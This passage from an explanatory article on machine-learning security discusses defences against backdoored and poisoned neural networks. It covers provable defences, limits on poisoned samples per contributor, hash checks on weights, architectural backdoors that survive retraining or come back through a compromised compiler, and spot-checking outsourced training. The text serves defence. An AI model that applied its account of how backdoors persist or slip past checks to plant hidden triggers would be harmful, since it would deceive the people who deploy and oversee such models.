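Christiano and colleagues' guarantees assume that the attacker chooses the function but that the trigger is random. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead let the attacker choose the input, but not the true labels. Their defence can therefore handle a trigger the attacker picked, like the yellow square, but only for tasks where a simple rule determines the true labels. Nobody knows such a rule for naming the road sign in a photograph from its pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques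 could one day work on real models.

### Controlling where data and weights come from

For most networks in use, a more practical way to plan without knowing the objective is to limit who can change the data and the weights. These provenance controls can also bound the number of poisoned samples. The voting method needs that bound because its guarantee holds only up to a certain number, and the owner can't tell from the votes how many there are. Suppose an owner accepts at most 5 samples from each contributor and is confident that no more than 4 contributors are malicious. The attackers can then add at most 20 samples, the number that the 50 traffic-sign networks tolerated for half of the test images. This limit depends on how well the owner checks identities, since one attacker with a hundred accounts could add 500 samples.

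The simplest control for weights is a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. If the original publisher announces the hash, a user can compare it with the hash of the downloaded copy. This would expose the altered copy of a public network that the attacker in the 2018 paper distributes, but not the Trojaned network from Gu and colleagues' dishonest firm, because the firm would add the Trojan before publishing the hash.

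Defenders also need to protect the network's structure. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) surveys backdoors that attackers build into this structure, which can survive even if the user resets and retrains the weights. The survey recommends finding and removing the suspicious paths, then exporting the model again with a trusted, signed compiler. The compiler turns the model into runnable code, so a compromised one could put the backdoor back.

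If the owner controls the network's structure, starting weights and random numbers, the attacker can control only the data. If the attacker's trigger rule can affect the network only through the labels, Kaneko's result applies, and a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct the rule. Letting the supplier choose the random numbers would allow the cosine construction.

An owner who hires a supplier to do the training can check the work by repeating part of it. Levine and Feizi's method suits this well because each network depends only on its part of the data and on fixed random numbers. If the supplier has edited 10 of 50 networks, an owner who retrains 10 at random and compares the weights has about a 92% chance of picking at least one of the edited ones. The owner needs the training data and software that gives exactly the same result on both parties' computers. For a single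 large network, the owner would have to repeat all the training they hired the supplier to do.
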